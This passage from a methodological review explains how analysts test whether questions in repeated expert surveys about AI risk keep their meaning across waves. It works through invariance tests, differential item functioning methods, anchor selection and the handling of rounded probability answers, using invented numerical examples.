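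In Chen's simulations, the change in fit also depended on the proportion of faulty items and on whether their faults all went in the same direction, so no cutoff works everywhere. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a much stricter cutoff of 0.002 for the CFI worked well in their simulations. Khademi and colleagues (2023) caution that 0.01 may not suit every test, estimation method, sample size or model. Most of the cutoffs also come from simulations with two groups, whereas the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has had four waves.

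In the invented example, an intercept shift of 0.60 lowers the CFI by about 0.09, so the analyst would notice it under any of these rules. A shift of just under 0.20 lowers the CFI by slightly less than 0.01 and passes Cheung and Rensvold's rule, even though the fourth item then rises about twice as much as the others and a fifth of the reported rise in the average is an artefact. The largest shift that passes the 0.002 cutoff is about 0.09, which accounts for a tenth of the reported rise.

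With 500 respondents in each wave, the chi-square test would almost certainly detect the intercept shift of nearly 0.20, so an analyst who relies on it would reach the opposite conclusion from one who relies on the CFI cutoff. It makes sense to report both results and the size of the shift, which readers can compare directly with the change in belief.

### When the same people answer twice

*Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (2026) notes that researchers test invariance between countries or demographic groups much more often than over time. Many who study change compare averages without any test, which can mislead even when the instrument is well established. The same paper cites a 2016 study by Eiko Fried and colleagues in which several widely used depression scales were not invariant from one assessment to the next.

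The model's setup depends on the survey's design. In a repeated cross-section, the analyst can treat the two waves as separate groups, as in a comparison of two countries. In a panel, each person's answers in the two waves are not independent. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* (2023) explains that analysts therefore often fit one model to a single group, with all of a person's answers in the same row of data.

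That model also needs to let the error of each item correlate with the error of the same item in the other wave. A panellist who understands "catastrophe" more broadly than most people will probably do so in both waves, so her answers to that question will be higher each time than her general level of concern would predict. Without these correlations, the analyst may overestimate how stable concern is, because similarity that comes from how panellists read an item can be counted as stability in their concern.

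### Answers in ordered categories

Many survey questions offer a few ordered options, such as "not worried", "somewhat worried" and "very worried", but the basic factor model assumes a continuous scale. *Sensitivity Analysis of Longitudinal Measurement Non-Invariance* (Liu, 2016) notes that this assumption may be acceptable when there are at least five categories and respondents use all of them. With fewer categories or lopsided answers, the estimates can be biased.

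For ordered answers, the model also assumes that each respondent has an underlying tendency towards worry on each item, which follows the factor equation, and that thresholds divide this tendency into categories. Suppose the threshold between "somewhat worried" and "very worried" is 1.5 in the first wave and 1.0 in the second. Someone whose tendency is 1.25 answers "somewhat worried" in the first wave and "very worried" in the second, without being any more worried. The model can represent beta change, the recalibration of a scale, as this kind of shift in thresholds.

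The test sequence therefore checks for equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts. Liu shows that a change in the average answer can be attributed to a change in belief only if the loadings, thresholds and error variances are all equal.

A yes/no item illustrates the reason. In the simulations in *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023), 28% of respondents answer yes to one such item. If the error variance becomes 2.25 times as large, the largest increase in the simulations, the share rises to 33%, even though neither people's beliefs nor the threshold has changed. Most people were below the threshold to begin with, so the extra noise pushes more people over it than back below it. Something like this could happen in an expert survey if a new wave included more people who were forming a view on the spot.

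Tse and colleagues measured how often this would mislead a researcher. They simulated two groups with the same average on the latent variable and equal loadings and thresholds, but made the error variance larger in one group for up to three of ten items. A researcher comparing average answers should have found a false difference about 5% of the time. In the worst case, with 500 people in each group, the rate was 19.5%.

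When items have three or more answer categories, comparing the estimated averages of the latent variable avoids this problem even if the error variances differ. With yes/no items it doesn't, because an analyst cannot separate a change in the average from a change in the error variance unless at least some error variances are equal. Of 31 published studies with ordered answers that Tse and colleagues reviewed, 18 had not tested strict invariance.

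The habit of reporting the share of researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance makes invariance harder to test, because it turns a percentage into a yes/no answer, and yes/no answers allow the weakest tests. With only one threshold per item, Liu explains, an analyst cannot test whether thresholds are equal across waves without further assumptions about the averages and variances in each wave, which may be hard to justify. Keeping three or more categories solves most of this problem. According to *Implications of Alternative Parameterizations in Structural Equation Models for Longitudinal Categorical Variables* (2025), an analyst can then fix the first two thresholds in each wave and estimate the average and variance of the underlying tendency from the data.

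The analyst's choice of which values to fix makes no difference in the initial model, where the alternatives all fit equally well. But Wu and Estabrook (2016), in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, showed that this choice can restrict the model once the analyst adds equality constraints, so that two analysts reach different conclusions from the same answers. They worked out how to set up each level of invariance so that the result doesn't depend on the choice. A related problem affects continuous answers when an analyst tests the loading of just one item. *Explaining Constraint Interaction* (2018) examines this problem for four items asked twice, where any of the three other items could set the scale.

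### Partial invariance

Full scalar invariance often fails, and for a long time researchers had no clear remedy except dropping items. In 1989 Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén argued that researchers could still compare averages if they identified the faulty items and let only those differ between waves, a condition that became known as partial invariance. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) used it to compare mood ratings from Minnesota and China, and showed that groups can be compared on the same scale even when some items work differently.

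In the invented example, the analyst begins with the scalar model, which fits badly. It implies that every item should rise by about 0.35, but three items rose by 0.20 and the fourth by 0.80. She suspects the fourth item, especially because the organisers reworded it, so she allows its intercept to differ between waves. The other three items now determine the change in concern, and they give the true value, 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25. The reworded item should have risen by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 but rose by 0.80, so the rewording must have increased its intercept by 0.60.

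She also did not have to drop the fourth item, which still helps show how concern varies between respondents within each wave but no longer contributes to the estimate of change.

*Psychometric refinement of the study-related perfectionism scale in Chinese adolescents* (2026) applies the procedure to 133 students who answered four questions about perfectionism twice, seven weeks apart. Equal loadings were acceptable (p = 0.25), but equal thresholds were not (p = 0.002). The researchers then kept the thresholds equal for only the two questions that seemed most stable, and this model was acceptable (p = 0.17). Even over seven weeks, half of the questions could not be assumed to work the same way, and with 133 students the tests had little power to detect smaller problems in the other two.

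*Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* uses the common rule that at least two item intercepts per latent variable must be invariant. If only one item is stable, the data cannot confirm that it is stable.

Two unchanged items may still be too few if the faulty items moved together. Suppose the organisers reworded two of the four questions, which raised each of those intercepts by 0.60. The four items then rise by 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.80. Concern may have risen by 0.25 while two intercepts rose by 0.60, or it may have risen by 1.00 while the other two intercepts fell by 0.60. Both models fit equally well, so to choose between them the analyst needs to know which questions the organisers changed.

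Software can help identify which constraint to relax by estimating how much relaxing each one would improve the fit. But each estimate assumes that all the other constraints are correct, so if several items are faulty, the software can flag a sound item instead. Choosing the items that anchor the scale is a separate problem, and item response models offer further ways to address it.

### A shift common to all items

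Partial invariance works because the faulty item stands out from the others. If all four intercepts rise by 0.60 instead, and concern rises by 0.25 as before, every item rises by 0.80. The scalar model then fits perfectly, every test in the sequence passes, and the analyst concludes that concern has risen by 1.00, four times the true change.

The factor equation shows that this is unavoidable. Take any amount c, add λc to the intercept of each item in the second wave, and subtract c from the average of the latent variable. The average answer to each item is then:

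(ν₂ + λc) + λ(κ₂ − c) = ν₂ + λκ₂

The two c terms cancel, so the averages are the same as before. Because the variances and correlations do not change either, no sample of any size can distinguish the two cases. This is also why the scalar test in the four-item example has only three degrees of freedom. Estimating the change in concern uses one of the four changes in average answers.

The same limit applies to models that allow every item to drift. Proust-Lima, Philipps and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data*, let each item change over time in its own way, but they must require these changes to sum to zero across items. Any change the items share is therefore attributed to the latent variable. In the example with one reworded question, this rule would put the rise in concern at 0.44. The reworded item would seem to have drifted upwards, and each of the three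 sound items downwards by a third as much.

A shift escapes detection only if it is proportional to the loadings. If two items have a loading of 0.8, two have a loading of 0.4, and a new web form adds 0.20 to every answer, concern will appear to have risen by 0.25 on the first pair and by 0.50 on the second. The scalar test can detect that discrepancy in a large enough sample. But questionnaire designers usually pick items with similarly high loadings, and the more similar the loadings are, the more of a uniform shift will look like a change in belief.

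Whether this matters depends on what might have changed between the waves. If the organisers reworded a few questions separately, the intercepts would be very unlikely to all move in proportion to their loadings. Other changes affect all the items at once, such as moving the whole block of questions behind a list of everyday harms or switching from interviews to a web form. Beta change, in which experts recalibrate how they use the response scale, could also lower every percentage they give. It is one of the more plausible explanations for a change in reported risk, and if it affects every item in proportion to its loading, a perfect result on the invariance tests is no evidence against it.

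## How do item response models find a question that has drifted?

Partial invariance allows an analyst to compare two waves even if a question has drifted, but she has to know which one. Item response models can help her find it. Psychometricians developed these models largely for exams, where they need to know whether a question is harder for one group of pupils than for another group with the same knowledge. They call this differential item functioning (DIF). In a repeated survey, the two groups are the respondents in two waves, and a question shows DIF if people with the same belief answer it differently in the second wave.

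### Discrimination and difficulty

An item response model gives the probability of each answer at every level of the latent variable, which this literature writes as θ (theta). Suppose a survey asks researchers whether they agree that "AI deserves extreme concern". The two-parameter logistic model for this item is:

P(agree | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is a researcher's general concern about AI, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first wave. The difficulty b is the level of concern at which a researcher is equally likely to agree or disagree. (In an exam, a harder question takes more ability to answer correctly.) The discrimination a determines how steeply the probability of agreeing rises with concern.

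If a is 1.5 and b is 1, 18% of researchers with average concern agree, as do 50% of those one standard deviation above average and 82% of those two standard deviations above. If a were 0.5, the figures would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so an answer would be much weaker evidence of a researcher's concern.

Fumiko Samejima's graded response model, from 1969, extends this approach to ordered answers. Suppose the survey instead asks how much concern AI deserves and offers "none", "a little", "substantial" and "extreme". The item then has one discrimination and three thresholds, b₁ to b₃, one for each step up the scale:

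P(answer at or above step r | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bᵣ)))

If a question has a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds of −2, −0.5 and 1, a researcher of average concern has a 95% chance of answering at least "a little", a 68% chance of at least "substantial" and an 18% chance of "extreme". Subtracting neighbouring figures gives a 5% chance of "none", 27% of "a little", 50% of "substantial" and 18% of "extreme". Merging the lower three answers reduces this to the two-parameter model, with a difficulty of 1. The discrimination corresponds to the loading in a factor model.

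### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is easiest to describe in terms of odds, the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds is aθ + d, where d = −ab. To let the item work differently in the second wave, analysts add a term to each parameter:

log-odds of agreeing in wave 2 = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

If only δ differs from zero, the item has uniform DIF, meaning the odds of agreeing change by the same factor for everyone. Suppose a year of heated public argument makes "extreme concern" sound like an ordinary phrase, and δ is 0.8. The odds are then 2.2 times as high at every level of concern. Agreement rises from 18% to 33% among researchers of average concern, from 50% to 69% among those one standard deviation above average, and from 82% to 91% among those two above.

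If γ differs from zero, the item has non-uniform DIF, and the change depends on how concerned the respondent is. For example, agreeing with the statement might become a sign of which side someone takes in a political dispute, and so depend less on concern. If the discrimination halves to 0.75 and the difficulty stays at 1, agreement rises from 18% to 32% among researchers of average concern but falls from 82% to 68% among those two standard deviations above it. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning* that the curves from before and after the change may cross at a level of concern that hardly any respondent has, in which case agreement shifts in the same direction for almost all respondents.

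### The Mantel–Haenszel method

The Mantel–Haenszel method detects uniform differential item functioning (DIF) without an item response model. The analyst groups respondents by their score on other items, compares the two waves within each group, and pools the results. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied the method to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*.

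In a hypothetical survey, 300 researchers in each of two waves answer the "extreme concern" item and several anchor items. The analyst assumes the anchor items work the same way in both waves. She divides the respondents by anchor score into three groups, each with 100 people from each wave.

| Anchor score | Agree in wave 1 | Agree in wave 2 | Odds in wave 1 | Odds in wave 2 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
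| Low | 10 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 30 | 49 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 2.24 |
| High | 60 | 77 | 1.50 | 3.35 | 2.23 |

For each stratum, she multiplies the number who agree in wave 2 by the number who disagree in wave 1, and divides by the 200 people in the stratum. The total over the three strata is (20 × 90 + 49 × 70 + 77 × 40) / 200 = 41.55. She then does the same with the waves swapped, which gives (10 × 80 + 30 × 51 + 60 × 23) / 200 = 18.55. The pooled odds ratio is 41.55 / 18.55 = 2.24, so people with the same anchor score have more than twice the odds of agreeing in wave 2 as in wave 1.

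To check whether chance could explain this, she compares the 146 people who agree in wave 2 with the 123 she would expect if the item worked identically in both waves. The resulting chi-square statistic is 17.3, far above 3.84, the value it would exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, converts the odds ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

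delta = −2.35 × ln(2.24) = −1.9

The sign of the delta depends on which wave is the reference. With wave 1 as the reference, the odds ratio is 1 / 2.24 and the delta is +1.9. Only its size matters for classifying the item. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) equates a delta of 1 with a fall from 50% to about 39% among people with the same belief, and a delta of 1.5 with a fall from 50% to 35%.

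ETS puts an item in category C, large DIF, if its delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The invented item barely qualifies, because its delta has a standard error of about 0.45 and could plausibly lie between 1.0 and 2.8. With 50 people per wave in each stratum and the same percentages, the item would drop to category B, intermediate DIF. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples.

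Without the strata, an analyst would see only that agreement rose from 33% to 49%, which could be due to a rise in concern. An analyst could also make the reverse error and mistake a rise in concern for DIF. Suppose that agreement stays at 10%, 30% and 60% in the three strata in both waves. If the strata had 150, 100 and 50 people in the first wave and 50, 100 and 150 in the second, overall agreement would rise from 25% to 42% without any DIF, because respondents became more concerned.

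Michaelides (2008), in *An Illustration of a Mantel-Haenszel Procedure to Flag Misbehaving Common Items*, applied the method to two successive years of the same test, which is close to the problem of a repeated survey. The test covered the visual and performing arts, and 69 of its 84 questions appeared in both years. Michaelides warns against automatically deleting flagged questions, because schools may have changed what they teach. In an expert survey, the method could flag a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks because researchers had learned something about cyberattacks. Deleting the question would discard a real change in belief, though one about that particular risk and not AI in general.

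*Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items* (Thayer and Zwick, 1994) discusses an extension by Nathan Mantel for ordered answers. It assigns a number to each answer category and tests whether the average answer differs between the two waves among people with the same anchor score.

The Mantel–Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose agreement in the invented survey rises from 10 to 20 in the low stratum, stays at 30 in the middle one and falls from 60 to 50 in the high one. The pooled odds ratio is then exactly 1, although agreement changed in two of the three strata.

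The method also depends on how well the score measures the belief. If concern has risen, second-wave researchers will tend to be more concerned than first-wave researchers with the same anchor score, because a short score is noisy and they come from a more concerned group. They will agree with the item more often, which looks like DIF. As Zwick (1989) recounts in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, Holland and Thayer showed that the method works correctly under the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. The total score then contains all the information the answers give about the belief. In the two-parameter model, where discrimination varies between items, the total score leaves some of that information out, so sound items can appear to have drifted.

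### Logistic regression and the likelihood-ratio test

In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed using logistic regression, which can detect both kinds of DIF. The analyst predicts the log-odds of agreeing from three things:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × wave + β₃ × score × wave

Here wave is 0 for the first wave and 1 for the second. The analyst fits the regression with and without the terms that contain wave, and tests whether those terms improve the fit by more than chance would. In a model without the last term, β₂ measures uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the link between score and answer has changed between waves, so the DIF is non-uniform.

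For the three strata in the table, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, β₂ is 0.81. Multiplying it by 2.35 gives a delta of 1.9, as in the Mantel–Haenszel calculation. Where the pooled odds ratio was 1, the effect of one step in the score fell from 1.29 to 0.71 in the regression, a drop that chance would produce only about 2% of the time.

Logistic regression still matches people by an observed score, so it has the same difficulty with short, noisy scores. It also assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the score.

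David Thissen, Lynne Steinberg and Howard Wainer described a test in 1993 that uses the latent variable itself. The analyst fits an item response model to both waves at once, keeping the parameters of the anchor items equal across waves and estimating the average and spread of concern in the second wave. She fits it once with the suspect item's parameters also equal, and once with them free to differ. If the item has not drifted, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods follows a chi-square distribution. For a two-parameter item, two parameters are freed, so this statistic has to exceed 6.0 to count as evidence of DIF. For a graded item with four answers, four parameters are freed and the statistic has to exceed 9.5.

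This likelihood-ratio test checks for changes in discrimination and in every threshold, and it accounts for the noise in scores based on few questions. However, the model has to describe the answers well. Wallin and Huang cite a study of international school tests in which some of the apparent DIF disappeared when the researchers allowed the response curves to be asymmetric. *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* (Kondratek and Grudniewska, 2014) also found in simulations that the simpler Mantel–Haenszel test detects uniform DIF more often.

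The mix of respondents to an expert survey may change along with the instrument. Moderated nonlinear factor analysis can handle both changes at once, because it lets several characteristics affect the average belief and the items' parameters. An analyst could include the wave, whether a researcher works in industry, and how long the researcher has been in the field. An interaction between wave and industry employment would show whether an item had drifted only among industry researchers, which a comparison of whole waves might miss. The analyst has to choose the characteristics and interactions in advance. Tree-based methods instead search the recorded characteristics for groups that answer an item differently, but this creates more chances for a false discovery.

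### Anchor items and relative DIF

All of these tests need some items that have not drifted, because a drift that all items share looks like a change in belief, as it does in the factor model.

Wallin and Huang show the effect of a bad anchor using five items of equal discrimination. Between two groups, the log-odds of a positive answer to these items shift by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 because of DIF. If an analyst wrongly uses the fifth item as her anchor, she sets its shift to zero, and the other four become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2. The estimated average of the latent variable rises by 0.8 to compensate, so her model fits the data exactly as well as the correct one. If the groups were two waves of a survey, she would report that concern had risen by 0.8 although it had not changed, and she would wrongly conclude that the three sound questions had drifted.

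The differences between items are the same in both accounts. The fourth item shifts by 0.6 more than the first, and the fifth by 0.2 more than the fourth. In 2015, Timo Bechger and Gunter Maris used this fact to build a test that compares pairs of items and so needs no anchor. The test can detect that two items have moved relative to each other, but it can't identify which one drifted, and it can't detect drift that is equal in both.

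Choosing an anchor question therefore requires information beyond the survey answers. An organiser can prefer questions whose wording, answer options and position in the questionnaire have stayed the same, and whose terms have not been in the news.

### Purification

Analysts who don't know which items have not drifted often select anchors by purification. They match respondents on a score from all the items, remove the items that appear to have drifted, recompute the score, and repeat until the set of flagged items stops changing.

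Matching on the total score is roughly equivalent to assuming that the average drift is zero. The table shows how purification would work for Wallin and Huang's five items if there were no sampling error. Purification drops an item from the score if its apparent shift exceeds 0.43, which corresponds to an ETS delta of 1.

| Item | True shift | Round 1, score from all five | Round 2, score from items 1 to 4 | Round 3, score from items 1 to 3 |
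|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

In the first round, only the fifth item exceeds the limit. Once that item is removed, the fourth exceeds it in the second round. The third round, with both items removed, gives the correct shifts.

Purification fails if most items have drifted together. Suppose the true shifts are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, perhaps because the organisers moved those last three questions to follow a list of alarming scenarios. The average is 0.48, so the two sound items appear to have shifted by −0.48 and the other three by 0.32. The analyst therefore removes the sound items. In the next round the three drifted items appear stable, so the procedure stops and she wrongly concludes that concern has risen by 0.8.

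Zwick's 2012 review found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF goes in one direction, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced. Shifts in opposite directions largely cancel in the total score, so removing items may mainly make the score noisier. Zwick recommends purification when the likely pattern is unknown. Organisers of an expert survey usually know which questions they changed, so they can check whether the procedure has kept the right items.

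Using more anchors measures the belief more precisely, but each additional anchor increases the risk of including an item that has drifted.

### Methods that choose their own anchors

Regularised methods estimate the drift of all items at once, without a list of anchors. They look for the parameters that minimise:

−log-likelihood + w × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_J|)

The last part is a penalty on the total size of the J items' drifts, weighted by w. When w is very large, every drift is estimated as zero. As the analyst lowers w, the worst-fitting items are the first to get nonzero drifts. She chooses w with a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters. Items whose drift remains zero serve as the anchors. David Magis and colleagues introduced this approach to DIF in 2015, and later versions cover the two-parameter model, graded answers and several respondent characteristics at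 once.

The penalty replaces the missing anchors with the assumption that the total drift is small. For items of equal discrimination, this amounts to assuming that the median drift is zero. In Wallin and Huang's example the drifts are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the median is zero and the method finds the right scale. It fails in the case where three of five items drifted by 0.8. The method selects a false account, in which concern rose by 0.8 and the two sound items drifted downwards, because the drifts in that account total only 1.6, while the true drifts total 2.4.

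Bayesian approximate invariance lets every item drift a little and assumes the drifts cluster around zero. Robust scaling treats drifting items as outliers from a pattern the other items share. If several methods give different estimates of the change in belief, Wallin and Huang recommend reporting the disagreement instead of picking the model that fits best.

Selecting anchors from the data also makes the results look more certain than they are. A standard confidence interval treats the anchors as known, although another sample might have led to a different set. In 2023, Yunxiao Chen and colleagues developed intervals and tests that don't require selecting anchors. These methods instead assume that the total size of the drifts is as small as possible, which the answers can't confirm.

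### Groups that nobody recorded

A test that compares waves groups respondents only by wave, but respondents in the same wave may interpret a question differently for reasons the organisers did not record. Some researchers might reserve "extreme concern" for extinction, while others apply it to mass unemployment. If the second group grew from a fifth to two fifths of respondents between waves, the test might detect drift but could not show that it came from two groups interpreting the question differently.

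Latent-class models estimate such groups from the answers. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) combines these models with the penalty on drift, so neither the groups nor the anchors have to be known in advance. The combined model uses graded answers and covers both kinds of DIF. It estimates each respondent's probability of belonging to each class and how each item works in each class.

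They tried the model on 4,967 people who had taken an online personality test, using 14 statements such as "I am tough-minded". The model with two classes fit best, and the smaller class contained about 11% of respondents. Only four of the 14 statements worked identically in both classes. In a model with a single class, women and men differed by about half a standard deviation, but in the two-class model this gap appeared as a difference in how likely they were to belong to each class. A reported difference between groups can therefore depend on whether the analyst allows for hidden classes, and the same would apply to a difference between survey waves.

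Hidden classes may differ in how concerned their members are rather than in how they read the questions. If the items work identically in every class, the model can't be distinguished from one with a single population in which concern is unevenly spread. An analyst would need other evidence, such as respondents' written explanations, to say what the classes are.

In Wallin and Huang's simulations, the model found nearly all the drifting items with 1,000 respondents and 15 four-point items. With two equal classes, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. But the simulated drifts were very large. The uniform shifts ranged from 1 to 1.5, whereas the "extreme concern" item shifted by only 0.81, which already put it in ETS's worst category. We can therefore learn little from the simulations about the drift that organisers would most plausibly face. Assigning individuals to classes was much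 harder, and the model misplaced 31% of them. Even with the true parameters, it would have misplaced 29%. Raising the sample to 5,000 did not help, but using 50 items reduced the error to 25%.

### Drift as a function of time

Grouping answers into waves is a simplification, because people answer on different days and some may have news that others lacked, as in LEAP's survey of April 2026. The model by Proust-Lima and colleagues uses the date of each answer instead. Each person's latent variable follows a smooth curve over time, and a graded response model connects the curve to the answers. To test for drift, the analyst adds a separate effect of time for each item.

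They applied it to 561 patients on a waiting list for a kidney transplant, who answered seven questions about depression at a total of 1,136 visits. Patients had been on the list for between a few days and more than three and a half years when they joined the study, so there were no natural waves to compare. Allowing the seven items to drift added 18 parameters and did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.19). The item closest to showing drift was "I still enjoy the things I used to enjoy" (p = 0.07).

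The same item appeared to work differently for patients on dialysis and patients not yet on it (p = 0.013), although a joint test of all the items was not significant (p = 0.27). One significant result among seven items is weak evidence. After allowing for this DIF, the difference in depression between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, and Proust-Lima and colleagues suggest that the item had accounted for most of the difference. But the estimated difference when patients joined the list hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.46 standard deviations, while its standard error rose from 0.17 to 0.41. The data may have been too limited to estimate the larger model precisely.

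### How many respondents and how many items?

Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests of 20 or 40 yes/no items with 100 to 10,000 people in each group. With up to 500 people per group, the methods missed most uniform shifts just below ETS's limit for negligible DIF. With 500 or more, they usually classified shifts about one and a half times that size as moderate or large. Non-uniform DIF was harder to find. Across all conditions, logistic regression missed 47% of items with non-uniform DIF and 24% of items with uniform DIF. For non-uniform DIF, Cichrová and colleagues recommend at least 500 people for most measures of its size and 1,000 for some.

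Very large samples, by contrast, can make the tests flag too many items. With 10,000 people in each group and severe DIF in a few items, the tests flagged up to 44% of the sound items, though always with negligible effects. The size of a drift therefore matters more than its statistical significance, but measures of size don't always agree. In data from 180,553 adolescents, 83% of 15-year-olds with an average symptom score reported trouble sleeping, compared with 70% of 11-year-olds with the same score. This difference is large on the Mantel–Haenszel delta, but negligible on another common measure under the new limits Cichrová and colleagues propose.

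The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of items tested. An analyst who tests ten items that have not drifted at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one if the tests are independent. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* cautions that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be errors.

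Expert surveys are more likely to have too few questions than too few respondents. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI had enough respondents in both 2022 and 2023 to detect a large uniform shift, but the methods also need other questions about the same belief. Michaelides had only five to seven shared questions on each version of the arts test, and Proust-Lima and colleagues had seven. Three yes/no anchors allow only four different scores, so people with quite different levels of concern end up in the same stratum. Graded answers help, since three anchors with four options each give ten possible scores.

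## How can probability estimates be put into a measurement model?

Factor models and item response models are designed for either a few ordered answers or a number that can vary freely in both directions. Answers to questions about AI catastrophe are usually percentages, which fit neither description well. Percentages cannot go below zero, close to where many answers about extinction lie, and respondents use only a few of the numbers available. An analyst has to decide what a reported "5%" represents before she can test several probability questions for invariance.

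### Rounding

Much of the evidence on how people round comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a panel survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of dozens of future events. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined seven waves of answers from 2002 to 2014. When asked for their chance of living to 75 or beyond, 22% of people answered 50, 20% answered 0 or 100, and 39% gave another multiple of 10. Only about 1% gave a number that was not a multiple of 5.

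About half of the respondents rounded more finely near the ends of the scale than in the centre, and about 5% did the opposite. Even so, rounding near zero can hide larger differences in odds than rounding near 50%. If someone rounds to the nearest 5, an answer of 5% covers beliefs from 2.5% to 7.5%, and the odds at the top of that range are more than three times those at the bottom. An answer of 50%, rounded to the nearest 10, covers 45% to 55%, and the odds differ by a factor of about 1.5.

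Rounding distorts a reported share most when the cut-off is a round number, as in ESPAI's share of researchers who answer 10% or more. A researcher who believes the risk is 6% will write 10% if she rounds to the nearest 10, and 5% if she rounds to the nearest 5. If researchers like her rounded more finely in a later wave, the share at 10% or more would fall even though nobody's belief had changed.

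In the American panel, rounding habits were fairly stable. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories by their most precise answer to the twelve questions that appeared in every wave. From one wave to the next, 41% to 44% of people stayed in the same category, and about 80% stayed or moved to an adjacent one. But between 2002 and 2014, the share of respondents who answered only 0 or 100 fell from 10% to 6.5%, while the share whose most precise answer lay between 1 and 4 or between 96 and 99 rose from 5% to 9%. New members joined the panel in those years, which may partly explain these changes.

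*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) proposed inferring each person's rounding habit from all of their answers, then replacing each number with the interval of beliefs it could represent. A later study treated the tails and the centre of the probability scale separately. For example, someone who answers 5, 85, 30 and 60 to four questions about personal finances appears to round to the nearest 5 in the tails and to the nearest 10 in the centre, so their 5 becomes 2.5 to 7.5 and their 30 becomes 25 to 35.

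If answers are treated as intervals, the share of worried researchers, meaning those who believe the risk is at least 10%, becomes a range. Suppose 25% of respondents answer more than 10%, another 20% answer exactly 10%, and those who answer 10% could believe anything from 5% to 15%. If nobody else's rounding crosses the cut-off, the share of worried researchers lies between 25% and 45%. With a range that wide, a fall of ten points between waves might go undetected. The method also needs many answers per person. The American panel supplied an average of 107, far more than an expert can give in one sitting.

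### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people answer 50% because they don't know. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) note that a surprising number of respondents had answered 50 in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In their two studies, this cluster disappeared when respondents saw a scale with explicit options instead of an open box. They concluded that the open format leads some people to think of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and use it to mean they have no idea.

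*What can we learn from the fifties?* points out that these answers distort averages. The distortion is large when the risk is small. Suppose that 4% of respondents write 50 in this sense and the rest average 8%. The mean is then 9.7%. If only 1% write 50 in the next wave, perhaps because more respondents have read about the subject, the mean drops to 8.4% while the median hardly changes.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, looked for ways to redistribute the excess 50s across the scale. Another option is to ask respondents whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances, as Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did in *Measuring risk perceptions* with 1,020 people who judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years.

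ESPAI's main risk question asks respondents to divide 100 points among five outcomes, so ignorance might look different there. Someone with no idea could put 20 points on each outcome, and would then count as giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

### The log-odds scale

Differences near zero are tiny in percentage points and large in odds. Going from 0.1% to 1% adds 0.9 points and multiplies the odds by ten. Adding the same 0.9 points to 50% multiplies them by 1.04. The usual way to respect this is to convert each answer p to log-odds before fitting a factor model:

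log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, 50% is 0, 10% is −2.2, 5% is −2.9, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9. The scale has no lower limit, so the model can't predict a negative probability.

The conversion also matters for invariance tests. Suppose typical answers to three questions are 1%, 10% and 50%, and everyone's odds double between two waves. The answers rise to 2%, 18% and 67%, or by 1, 8 and 17 points, but each rises by 0.69 on the log-odds scale. A factor model of the raw percentages allows for unequal movement through its loadings, but loadings estimated from small differences between respondents would be roughly in the ratio 1 to 9 to 25. Given the third question's 17-point rise, the model would predict a rise of about 6 points in the second question instead of 8. With a large enough sample, the test would therefore show drift in the second question, even though it had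 worked the same way in both waves.

Answers of 0% are the main difficulty, because their log-odds are minus infinity. Expert surveys contain many of them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from the 2023 ESPAI, where the median probability for full automation of labour within ten years was 0%.

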